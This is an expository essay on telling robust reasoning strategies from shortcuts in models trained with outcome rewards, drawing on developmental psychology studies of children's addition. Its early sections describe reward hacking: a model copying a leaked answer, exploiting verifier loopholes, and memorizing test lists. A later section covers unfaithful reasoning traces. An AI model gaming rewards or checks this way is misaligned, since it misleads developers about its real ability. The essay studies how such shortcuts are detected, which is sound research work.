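# Telling robust reasoning strategies from shortcuts in models trained with outcome rewards

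## Why a correct answer does not reveal how it was reached

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually depends only on whether the final result is right. This outcome reward takes little compute to calculate and has produced large gains, but it doesn't show how the model got each answer. Two models can have the same score even though one learned a method that works on every problem of the kind and the other learned to exploit an accidental feature of the training problems. The second model's score will collapse on problems that lack that feature.

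Psychologists who study children faced this difficulty long before language models existed. A child who says that 9 and 3 make 12 may have counted, remembered the sum or guessed. Researchers learned to infer the method from how long the child took, which problems the child got wrong, and what the child said and did while solving them. Some researchers now want to study AI systems in a similar way.

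### How training on outcomes works

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a language model trained only to predict text. They gave it problems with known answers and told it to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. Fixed rules checked the answer and the layout. The team put no constraint on the content of the reasoning because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

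The general name for this approach is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and the program that decides whether an output earns the reward is the verifier. A round of training starts with one problem, on which the model makes a group of separate attempts. These differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The verifier compares each final answer with the stored one or, for a programming task, runs the code against tests. A correct attempt typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0 or −1, as *F-GRPO* (2026) sets out. DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then converts each reward into an "advantage":

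advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the tokens in an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Pang and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* that GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the attempt, regardless of the token's role.

Suppose the problem is 17 × 6, and a stray comment in the prompt contains the answer. The model makes four attempts.

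| What the model did | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied 10 by 6 and 7 by 6, then added | 102 | 1 | +1 |
| Copied the number in the comment | 102 | 1 | +1 |
| Multiplied, with a slip | 92 | 0 | −1 |
| Multiplied, with a different slip | 112 | 0 | −1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Multiplying correctly and copying receive the same advantage. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes the same problem in models that reason about sound, where careful analysis of a recording earns no more reward than a lucky guess.

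Outcome rewards still affect which strategies a model learns. Pang and Wang show that, averaged over many attempts, GRPO credits each token roughly in proportion to how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer. Strategies that succeed more often therefore become more common, which is often what the developer wants. In the example, however, training favors the strategy the developer doesn't want. Suppose the model multiplies in half of its attempts, getting 70% of them right, and copies in the other half, getting all of them right. The average reward is then 0.85. In a large group, copying has an average advantage of about +0.42 and multiplying about −0.42, so training will move the model toward copying for as long as the comments stay in the prompts.

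Rewarding the steps as well as the answer may not solve the problem. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer mathematics and programming questions many times, and sorted the attempts by whether the reasoning was sound and whether the answer was right. It then scored the attempts with an outcome reward and with two process reward models, which are separate models that grade intermediate steps. Both kinds of reward tracked the correctness of the answer much more closely than the soundness of the reasoning. Attempts that reached the right answer through unsound reasoning scored about as well as good solutions, while sound reasoning with a wrong final answer scored about as badly as complete failures. This is true by construction for the outcome reward, so the finding is about the process reward models, though two models are a small sample.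 The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that step-by-step rewards are harder to collect, and easier to exploit when they are badly specified.

### Strategies, robust strategies and shortcuts

A *strategy* is the procedure that produced a particular answer. It is defined per answer because one person or model may use several strategies on the same kind of problem, as the model in the table did. A *robust strategy* keeps giving correct answers across the intended class of problems, even when irrelevant features change. A *shortcut* earns credit only while some cue or weakness in the checking is present. Such a weakness is a *loophole* if it is a leaked answer or a fault in the verifier that lets a model earn reward without solving the task.

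*How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) describes two shortcuts from earlier AI systems. A program that identified malignant tumors in skin photographs relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, since photographs of harmless growths tended not to include one. A language system did well on a reasoning test because correct options were more likely to contain certain words, such as "not". In both cases the cue did predict the answer in the data used. The ruler is a shortcut only because doctors want a program that works on photographs from any clinic. It would be a good feature for someone who only wanted to sort that one set of photographs. So we must state which problems a strategy is supposed to cover before we can call it a shortcut, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

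In everyday speech a shortcut is a quick way of doing something, but here it means a strategy that gives correct answers only for some inputs. To add 3 and 9, a child can count all the way from one to twelve, or start at nine and count three more. Psychologists call the second method the min strategy, because the number of steps equals the smaller (minimum) of the two numbers. It skips three quarters of the counting in this example and gives the right sum for every pair of whole numbers, so it is robust. A shortcut can also be laborious. A program that lists every test input next to its expected output may run to thousands of lines, and it fails on any input that isn't in the list.

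Some failures on new problems involve neither a misleading cue nor a fault in the verifier. Pang and Wang trained a model to find the strings of digits that a given function would turn into a given result. On problems like those in training, it reasoned backward through the function in 85% of its attempts and reached about 90% accuracy. On three harder sets, with longer strings or other changes, the share of backward reasoning fell below 50%. The model often guessed whole strings one after another instead, which was far too slow, and in many cases it continued until it hit the limit on output length. Its accuracy on the hardest set was 6%. Yet its earlier score did not come from a shortcut, since backward reasoning is the method the researchers wanted. A collapse on new problems is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about how a model reached its earlier answers.

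### Removing the cue

The most direct test for a shortcut is to remove the suspected cue, change as little else as possible, and check whether the answer is still correct. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts the classic case of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans could perform without his trainer present, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. By 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. Pfungst's conditions removed that cue without making the arithmetic any harder.

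With the multiplication problem, an experimenter can delete the comment or falsify it. Falsifying it is usually more informative, because if the comment now gives 347 and the model answers 347, copying is almost the only explanation, whereas a wrong answer after a deletion might be an ordinary mistake. If the weakness is in the verifier, the experimenter closes the loophole. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) did this on a task that asks for a general rule about a set of trains. Renaming the trains leaves a real rule valid but breaks a memorized list of labels. An experimenter can also remove information that a legitimate method would need. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes an AI system that kept answering questions about scientific diagrams when experimenters withheld the diagrams.

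Checking the same output twice, as Helff and colleagues did, is different from asking the model to try again. A model that copied the answer from the comment may multiply once the comment is deleted. A correct answer after the deletion therefore shows that the model has another strategy available, but is little evidence of which strategy produced the original answer. The experimenter then has to compare rates over many attempts. If deleting the comment lowers accuracy from 100% to 70%, at least 30 in every 100 of the original correct answers depended on it, but the test does not show which ones.

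Failure after the change can also mislead, because it is hard to remove only one thing. Mitchell's example is a dispute about infants. In a 2007 experiment, babies reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down, and the experimenters concluded that babies favor helpful behavior. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to other scenes, the babies' choices shifted with it. In 2015 the original study's first author replied that the new scenes might have hidden the fact that the climber had a goal. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, 17 years after the original experiment, found no significant preference for the helper, so the skeptics seem to have been right.

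Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply to language models the idea of "task demands" from developmental psychology, meaning extra difficulties in a test that can hide an ability. The probabilities that some of the small models assigned to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, yet these models did poorly when asked directly for a judgment. An experimenter who rewords a problem to remove a cue may accidentally add such a demand.

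The larger limitation is that someone has to think of the cue first. The investigators of 1904 knew to worry about the trainer but not about the questioner's face. Developers can search for some loopholes in advance. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes probing the verifier before training starts for defects such as a code checker that runs only the tests the model can see, or one that accepts printed text as proof of a correct program. This is worth doing, but it won't find a cue like a ruler in a photograph, because there the checker works properly and the accidental cue is in the problems themselves.

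### Other evidence about strategies

When nobody knows which cue to remove, researchers can still look for evidence of the procedure itself. Developmental psychologists have relied mainly on solution times, errors, and children's own reports. A procedure with more steps should take longer, so the problems that slow a child down suggest what the steps are. Errors help distinguish procedures because different procedures go wrong on different problems. Children can also report what they did, while the experimenter watches for moving fingers or lips that confirm or contradict the report. For reasoning models, the rough equivalents are the length of the reasoning trace, the pattern of wrong answers, and the content of the trace. To use any of this evidence, researchers need some idea of the candidate strategies, but they don't need to know which cue a shortcut might be using.

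*Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (Frank, 2023) argues that methods from developmental psychology can help to reveal what abstractions lie behind a model's behavior, complementing the usual computational tools. In an April 2023 thread, Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford University, compares one output from a model to one measurement of one person, which is too little evidence for conclusions about human reasoning. He asks for dozens of test items and dozens of outputs, several ways of phrasing the task, an argument that the task measures the ability in question, and a control condition that differs only in that ability. The items should also be absent from the training data.

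Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took up Frank's argument in her 2023 article and developed it in a December 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The lecture, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"* (Mitchell, 2025), treats babies, animals and AI systems as minds that one cannot assume work like an adult human's. In a follow-up article in *AI Magazine*, "Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models" (2026), Mitchell urges researchers to guard against their own habit of seeing human qualities in fluent text and to design controls for other strategies that could produce the same behavior. She considers the use of such controls perhaps the most important principle, and one that AI evaluation largely ignores. She also wants researchers to vary the test items, investigate mechanisms, separate what a system can do from what a particular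 test lets it show, and study errors and negative results as closely as successes.

For example, she and Martha Lewis took puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and restated them with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models tested did substantially worse. In a later study on a set of visual puzzles called ConceptARC, her group asked models to state the rule they had used, and found that correct answers did not always come with the intended rule.

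Most outcome rewards check much less than a complete proof, often just a final number or a finite set of tests, and a shortcut can satisfy either one. Mathematicians can check a complete proof line by line, and a valid proof stays valid however the model found it. Research mathematics, where an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question, in May 2026, therefore gives strong support to the view of Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he calls it more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount their successes because of how they came about. Mitchell replies in the same essay that people need right answers for the right reasons if they are to trust these systems, including in fields where nobody can verify the result.

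## Solution times in children's addition

Six-year-olds make few mistakes on small sums, so a researcher can learn little from their errors about how they add. In *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, Suppes and Groen (1967) gave 30 first-graders every addition problem with a total of five or less. No problem was missed by more than seven children, and most were missed by only one or two. They therefore looked at solution time, the time from seeing a problem to answering it. They assumed that each count takes a child some time, so different ways of counting would make different problems slow.

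### From counts to seconds

Suppes and Groen imagined the child working a counter that allows two operations, setting it to a number and raising it by one. Setting it takes the same time whatever the number, and each further count takes the same time however high the count has reached. The solution time is then

T = a + b × (number of counts)

where b is the time per count and a covers everything else, such as reading the problem and pressing a button. For the min strategy, counting on from the larger number, this becomes

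T = a + b × (smaller addend)

where an addend is either of the two numbers in the problem. A child who counts everything from one makes as many counts as the total, and a child who remembers the answer makes none.

| Strategy | Predicted time | Counts for 3 + 2 | Counts for 7 + 2 | Counts for 5 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting everything from one | a + b × (sum) | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Min strategy | a + b × (smaller addend) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
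| Recalling the answer | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values of a and b are unknown in advance and may differ between strategies, but the formulas still predict which problems will take longer. Going from 3 + 2 to 7 + 2 should slow down only a child who counts everything, and going from 7 + 2 to 5 + 4 should slow down only a child who uses the min strategy.

For his dissertation, *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, Groen (1967) tested 37 first-graders in a suburb of San Francisco. Their teachers had not taught them any particular way of counting. Once a day for five days, each child saw all 55 problems with totals up to nine and answered by pressing one of ten numbered buttons. Groen treated the first day as practice. He kept only correct answers, since a child who gets a sum wrong may not have followed any of the counting procedures. He also dropped answers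 that took ten seconds or longer, because these tended to come from bored children.

Groen then fitted five versions of the formula to each child's average times. One version assumed that the child counted everything, and the other four assumed counting on from the left, right, smaller or larger number. The min strategy fitted best for 20 of the 37 children, and those fits were unlikely to be due to chance. Counting everything fitted one child best, and none of the five versions fitted the other 16. For the 20 min-strategy children pooled together, the time per count was 0.34 seconds, and the formula accounted for 57% of the variance in times between problems. It fitted worst on ties, problems such as 3 + 3 that repeat a number, which the children answered much faster than it predicted. When Groen assumed that they knew the ties by heart, the time per count rose to 0.41 seconds and the share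 of variance to 76%.

Groen and John Parkman's 1972 paper "A chronometric analysis of simple addition" made the min model famous and put the time per count at 0.41 seconds. Siegler writes in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* that by the late 1980s psychologists had accepted the model for about 15 years. It had fitted data from groups and individual children, in Europe and North America, and in ordinary and special education.

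A good fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, though, because the strategies' predictions overlap. When the smaller addend is larger, the total tends to be larger too. Groen calculated that if children always used the min strategy, a researcher who wrongly assumed that they counted everything would still find times rising with the total, at about a quarter of the true time per count. His pooled data were close to this, with times rising by 0.09 seconds per unit of the total. The case for the min strategy therefore depended on it fitting much better than the alternatives Groen thought to test. It also depended on the assumption that all the children used the same method, which Suppes and Groen had stated in their analysis of group averages.

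### Siegler's 1987 study

Robert Siegler, then at Carnegie Mellon University, tested that assumption in a 1987 paper, "The perils of averaging data over strategies". He timed kindergartners, first-graders and second-graders on simple addition, as others had, but he also asked them how they had solved the problems. A trial was one child's attempt at one problem. When he averaged the times over all trials, he found the usual straight-line increase in solution time with the smaller addend. From these averages alone, he would have concluded that young children consistently use the min strategy.

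But the children described five different approaches, and most children described at least three. They reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials. On other trials they said, for example, that they had counted from one or had simply known the answer.

Young children's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong, so Siegler checked them against the solution times. He sorted the trials by the strategy the child reported and fitted the min model to each group separately. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in the undivided data or in earlier studies. For each of the other reported strategies, it explained less than 40%. If the children had made up their reports, each group would have contained a similar mix of strategies, and the model should have fitted all the groups about equally well. Siegler concluded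 that the children had used the five strategies they described, and had used each one on the trials where they reported it.

He concluded that "the min model is wrong", by which he meant that children of this age do not consistently add by counting on from the larger number. Children do sometimes count on this way, and the 86% is among the best evidence for it. His finding may also explain why no formula fitted the times of so many of Groen's children. Even for the 20 children who fitted the min model, it explained only 12% to 52% of the variance in each child's times. A child who counted on for some problems and remembered the answers to others would produce that kind of partial fit.

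Children also mix strategies on harder sums. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found nine strategies among third- and fifth-graders working on problems such as 34 + 68. Individual fifth-graders used more strategies than individual third-graders, so children do not necessarily become more uniform in their methods as they get older.

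### How a mixture can look like one strategy

The averages fitted the min model well even though children reported using the min strategy on only about a third of trials. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose children attempt four problems ten times each. Recalling the answer always takes 2 seconds. Counting everything from one takes 6 seconds, because all four totals are ten. The min strategy takes 2 seconds plus half a second per count.

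| Problem | Recall (2.0 s) | Min strategy | Counting from one (6.0 s) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | 8 trials | 2 trials at 2.5 s | none | 2.1 s |
| 8 + 2 | 7 trials | 2 trials at 3.0 s | 1 trial | 2.6 s |
| 7 + 3 | 6 trials | 2 trials at 3.5 s | 2 trials | 3.1 s |
| 6 + 4 | 5 trials | 2 trials at 4.0 s | 3 trials | 3.6 s |

The children used the min strategy on only 8 of the 40 trials, but the averages lie exactly on the line T = 1.6 + 0.5 × (smaller addend). A researcher who saw only the last column would find that the min model explained 100% of the variance, and would correctly estimate the time per count as half a second. Recall and counting from one each take the same time on all four problems, so neither alone could produce the rise in the averages.

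Most of the rise comes from a change in the mix of strategies. The average time increases by 1.5 seconds from 9 + 1 to 6 + 4, and the min trials account for only 0.3 seconds of that. The other 1.2 seconds come from counting from one, which replaces recall on three trials in ten. This shift is fairly realistic, since Siegler found that children count from one mainly when both numbers are large.

The individual times would have shown the mixture. On 6 + 4, the average is 3.6 seconds, but only two of the ten times are near it, at 4 seconds. Five are 2 seconds and three are 6 seconds. Real times vary more and the clusters overlap, but the spread is still worth checking before fitting a line to the means.

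The same mistake can distort comparisons between groups of people. Geary and Wiley (1991), in *Cognitive Addition*, gave simple addition problems to 60 young adults and 60 adults aged 60 to 82, and classified the strategy used on every trial. The young adults were faster overall, but when people recalled the answer from memory, the two groups did not reliably differ in retrieval speed. The overall difference may have arisen because the older adults were slower to take in the digits and say the answer. The older adults also used a more mature mix of strategies. Earlier research on aging had usually averaged across strategies, and Geary and Wiley argue that its estimates of mental speed would almost certainly be biased if young and old people used different mixes.

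### When people choose the problems

Sorting trials by strategy removes the averaging error but leaves another, because people don't choose a strategy for each problem at random. Siegler compares 9 + 1 with 5 + 5. The min strategy takes a tenth as many counts as counting from one on 9 + 1, but half as many on 5 + 5. Young children also find each count harder when they start from an arbitrary number than when they start from one. They use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 and count from one more on 5 + 5. Comparing average times for the two strategies therefore overstates how much time the min strategy saves, because children use it more on easier problems.

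The bias can even make the slower of two strategies look faster. Suppose a person can multiply mentally or with a calculator. An easy problem takes 4 seconds mentally and 8 with the calculator, while a hard one takes 30 seconds mentally and 10 with the calculator. If the person chooses the faster method for each problem, the recorded times are 4 seconds for mental calculation and 10 for the calculator, so mental calculation looks more than twice as fast. If the person had used both methods on both problems, mental calculation would have averaged 17 seconds and the calculator 9.

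*Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication* (Siegler and Lemaire, 1997) introduced the choice/no-choice method to correct for this. In the choice condition, people solve each problem however they like. Each strategy also has its own no-choice condition, in which the experimenter tells people to use that strategy on every problem. Solution times can then be compared fairly because every strategy is used on the same easy and hard problems. The researcher can also check whether people in the choice condition picked the strategy that works best for them on each problem.

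Siegler and Lemaire used the method in three experiments with people in their twenties and seventies, who solved multidigit multiplication problems mentally, with a calculator, or with pencil and paper. Differences in the strategies' speed and accuracy best predicted how often people chose each one on a given problem. Both age groups also did better when they could choose a strategy than when they couldn't. Selection is therefore a serious problem for ordinary timing studies, because times from free choice become more misleading as people get better at matching strategies to problems.

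Researchers have since used the method for other tasks, including spelling and judging quantities, and *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* reviews the first decade or so of this work. The method depends on the experimenter being able to impose each strategy. An experimenter can take away a calculator, but can't make a child remember an answer the child never learned. People may also be clumsy with a strategy they would never have picked. No-choice times measure how well a strategy performs on a problem, not which strategy someone used when free to choose.

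### Recall or very fast counting?

Adults answer 3 + 2 in well under a second, and psychologists long agreed that they recall the answer rather than count. Researchers have found it very hard to confirm or refute this with solution times. The distinction matters because a person can recall only the answers they have learned but can add any two whole numbers by counting.

Adults take slightly longer to add when the smaller addend is larger, which would not happen if they recalled every answer in the same time. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) recounts that Groen and Parkman found a rise of 0.02 seconds for each unit of the smaller addend. Groen and Parkman considered this too fast for counting. They suggested that adults nearly always recall the answer, but count on about 5% of trials, when recall fails. Counting at 0.41 seconds per step on one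 trial in twenty would add about 0.02 seconds per step to the average, which matches the observed rise. Groen and Parkman thus explained adults' times by a mixture of strategies, but took children's times as evidence of just one.

Adults' times rise with the size of the numbers even on trials where they report recalling the answer, so occasional counting cannot be the whole explanation. Retrieval theorists therefore argue that recall itself is slower for larger sums. Children practice larger sums less often and make more mistakes when counting them out, which can leave wrong answers in memory that compete with the right one. Problems with larger numbers may also interfere more with one another. Some of the evidence comes from invented sums such as A + 3, for which the experimenter controlled how much people practiced each problem and how much the problems overlapped. Barrouillet and Thevenot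 report that the rise appeared when differences in practice and interference were combined, and that the experimenter attributed it to recall. Recall can therefore, at least in principle, produce a slope that resembles counting.

Barrouillet and Thevenot nevertheless argued for counting. They analyzed the times of 91 adults on the 16 problems with numbers from one to four. Each adult had solved each problem six times. Apart from ties, which were fast, times rose steadily with both numbers. Adults took 673 milliseconds on average to answer 2 + 1 and 768 to answer 2 + 4. The researchers proposed that adults move along a mental number line or a sequence of number words, much as a child counts but far faster.

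A 2012 study that Barrouillet and Thevenot describe gives this idea some support. Adults saw the operation sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers, which sped up addition and subtraction but not multiplication. A person who has seen only a plus sign cannot yet recall any particular sum, so the sign may start a general procedure.

Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, in which 90 adults solved all 81 sums of two numbers from one to nine. They collected strategy reports in a separate session, so that the questions would not affect the solution times, and concentrated on the people who said that they recalled the small sums. These people's times still rose with the size of the numbers, but only when neither number was larger than four. The researchers attributed this limit to attention,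 which can hold about four items at once. In their view, people count so quickly that they notice only the result and mistake the counting for recall. If that is right, asking people how they got the answer will not settle whether they counted or recalled it.

They also argued that practice could not explain such a large rise. When people decide whether a string of letters is a word, a fall in the word's frequency from about 3,000 to 60 per million slows them by only about 15 milliseconds. Children took over 90 milliseconds longer to solve 2 + 4 than 2 + 1, although both sums are probably very familiar. This comparison is suggestive, but recognizing a word and recalling a sum are different tasks, and retrieval theorists also have explanations other than practice.

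Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, examined the same results and found several problems with the counting theory. According to that theory, adults count through both numbers, so two problems with the same total should take the same time, but the frequent recallers were 48 milliseconds faster at adding 1 and 4 than at adding 2 and 3. Chen and Campbell also saw no break at four. Among problems without a one, average times rose by a steady 45 milliseconds per unit of the total from five to eight, a range that includes problems such as 2 + 6. They also found it strange that adults would have automated counting through both numbers when children usually abandon it for the min strategy. Finally, they showed that an existing model of recall, in which memories of similar problems interfere with one another, predicted the times "with high precision".

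Barrouillet and Thevenot's earlier data weaken the objection about equal totals. Adding 1 and 4 took 720 milliseconds (averaged over the two orders) and adding 2 and 3 took 711, which is about what the counting theory predicts. But in the same data, adding 3 and 4 took 742 milliseconds and adding 2 and 4 took 758, although the theory predicts that 3 and 4 should take longer because they require an extra count. Assuming a very fast min strategy would not solve the theory's problems either. It would explain why 1 + 4 might be quicker than 2 + 3, but it would also make 1 + 2 and 1 + 7 equally fast, whereas Chen and Campbell found that problems containing a one get slower by about 20 milliseconds per unit of the total over that range.

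If children move from counting to recall, their solution times should change as they grow older. In *Developmental changes in size effects for simple tie and non-tie addition problems*, Bagnoud, Dewi and colleagues (2021) timed 133 children in first to fifth grade and 34 adults. In first grade, ties with totals up to eight took longer as the numbers grew, but by third grade they no longer did, as one would expect if children first count the ties and then memorize them. For non-tie problems, they found no rise in solution times across totals of eight, nine and ten in any age group, even first grade.

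Counting, as well as recall, could produce a flat stretch like this one. In the group of problems that Bagnoud and colleagues used for these totals, the smaller number averages 2.5 when the total is eight and 3 when it is nine or ten. A child who always used the min strategy would therefore slow down only a little from eight to nine and not at all from nine to ten.

In *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, which appeared online in October 2025, Andras and Macizo (2026) tried to test the two theories directly against each other. They timed 61 first- and sixth-graders on single-digit addition. For ties, they confirmed that times rose with problem size in first grade but no longer did by sixth grade. For other problems, times rose with size in both grades. They consider this inconsistent with the fast-counting theory, which proposes different processes for problems with very small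 numbers and for slightly larger ones, and conclude that children move from counting to recall on both sizes of problem.

This result favors the retrieval theorists, though not decisively. Both theories predict that older children's times rise on the smallest problems, so the evidence against fast counting comes from the slightly larger ones, where Bagnoud and colleagues had found a flat stretch. The sample was also small, with 61 children across the two grades. The finding is mainly evidence against a limit of four on fast counting, so someone who believes that adults can count quickly beyond four could accept it without much difficulty. Recall still seems the better explanation overall, because Chen and Campbell's model covers the smallest problems without a separate process.

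Suppes and Groen had foreseen the difficulty in 1967. They pointed out that a child might look up answers in a mental table, and that one could choose search times for the table that made its predictions identical to those of the min model. Solution times could not then separate the two, however many children took part. Timing can distinguish strategies only when they predict different times for at least some problems, so a researcher has to work out what the rival strategy predicts before taking a good fit as evidence.

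## Reasoning length as a substitute for solution time

Researchers who want to study a reasoning model as Groen studied first-graders usually measure reasoning length, the number of tokens in the reasoning trace, instead of solution time in seconds. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 uses more tokens on complex tasks than on simple ones, although it sometimes reasons at great length about an easy question.

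Most research on reasoning length tests whether models write more on problems that take people longer. Groen instead used children's solution times to work out which strategy they were using. A model's reasoning length could closely match human solution times and still reveal little about its strategy.

### Why not use seconds?

The time a model takes to answer depends on factors unrelated to the problem, such as the speed of the chips. Companies also usually process requests from many users in batches, so the same answer can take longer when the servers are busy. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, MIT researcher Andrea de Varda counted tokens instead because processing time depends more on hardware than on the model's effort.

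Even on a machine with no other work, timing a model in seconds would add little to counting its tokens. A language model produces each token with one pass through its network, and each pass takes nearly the same amount of computation, whether the token is a comma or the last digit of a hard sum. The computation per token rises slowly as the text gets longer, because there is more earlier text to process. A model can do more computation on a difficult step only by writing more tokens, whereas a person can pause to think.

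The counting models of children's addition predicted a fixed time plus a constant time per count. The equivalent for a reasoning model is

L = a + b × (number of steps)

where L is the reasoning length, b is the number of tokens per step, and a covers everything else, such as restating the problem. This formula is less secure for models than for children. A model can carry out several steps within one pass and write only the result, as it does when it answers 17 × 6 with no working. It can also write hundreds of tokens that don't advance the solution. The token count therefore measures roughly how much computation the model did, but not how much of it contributed to the answer.

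### Where models and people both take long

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) timed human volunteers and counted models' reasoning tokens on seven kinds of problem. These were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning about everyday situations, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one colored grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

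*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarizes the main result as two correlations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The correlation between DeepSeek-R1's reasoning length and human solution time averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and was 0.97 across kinds of problem. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles took the most of both. De Varda and colleagues found similar patterns in five other open models.

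The 0.57 is better evidence than the 0.97 that length tracks the difficulty of particular problems. The 0.97 comes from only seven pairs of averages, and the tasks range from short sums to grid puzzles, so even a crude measure of difficulty would put them in roughly the right order.

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) shows how much averaging can raise such correlations. Davidson asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice should be harder when both posts contain the same slur, because the slur no longer helps to tell them apart. In those cases, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more tokens. Yet for individual decisions, human time and model length correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions by the combination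 of slurs in each pair, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Both results are informative, since averaging removes a lot of noise from human response times, but a correlation of 0.9 between averages is compatible with a very weak relationship between single attempts.

Abductive reasoning, or choosing the best explanation for some facts, provides another test. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" had to make something seem like part of the act. People and models had to decide whether this was because Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or because Alec's phone had rung during a performance. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, chose such problems because their form doesn't reveal how hard they are. With syllogisms, a model might have learned which forms are hard and write more when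 it sees one.

Arthur collected answers to 160 problems from 120 people, each of whom solved 40. After he controlled for problem length, which strongly affects reading time, the correlations between the time people took and the length of a model's reasoning ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. The correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning and which he asked to think step by step, and DeepSeek-R1's correlation of 0.33 was not reliably higher. When Arthur sampled 25 answers to each problem from GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of two open OpenAI models, and averaged their lengths, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

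The relationship doesn't appear on every task. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, had models match invented words with real ones by meaning, a task Italian speakers had done in an earlier study. In the two reasoning models they tested, they found no consistent relation between the number of reasoning tokens and how difficult the questions were for people. People answer such questions largely by intuition, so their thinking may involve few steps that a reasoning trace could reflect.

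### Three objections to the comparison

De Varda's paper drew three critical letters in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue that models may have learned to write more about harder problems without needing the extra text, because they train on examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions. They varied the reasoning length of GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of the two OpenAI models, and in one condition removed the trace altogether. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens for two-digit sums as for one-digit sums, although people took longer over the two-digit ones.

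In their reply, de Varda and colleagues maintain that reasoning traces "are linked to accuracy and capture key dimensions of problem complexity". Davidson adds that many of these models learn only partly by imitation, since reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can also shape reasoning length.

The accuracy result does not rule out a link between length and steps. A child who counts more slowly takes longer without becoming more accurate, but the time per count still shows that the child is counting. The condition with no trace is stronger evidence against such a link. If a model can solve the same problems without writing anything, the procedure that produces its answers may run inside the network, and the number of tokens in its trace need not reflect the steps of that procedure.

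The second letter, from Y. Hu, concerns faithfulness, or whether a trace reflects what determined the answer. According to Hu and Wang, it suggests that the tokens may be "performative scaffolding" that influences later text without representing the underlying computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces need not be faithful for their length to predict human solution times. De Varda had already said in the MIT News article that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. Their reply is a reasonable defense of the correlation, but if traces aren't faithful, researchers lose much of what they would need to infer a strategy, because the number of written steps may not reflect the steps that produced the answer.

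Marin Dujmović objected to inferring mechanism from correlated behavior. A bird and a car might both take longer on longer journeys, Dujmović argued, but nobody would conclude that they move in the same way. De Varda and colleagues agreed that they had not shown that people and models share a mechanism. They called the correlation "an empirical phenomenon worth explaining" and placed it at the rational level, meaning it concerns how a system distributes effort over problems, not the procedure it follows. That seems right, so their result is not evidence about strategies.

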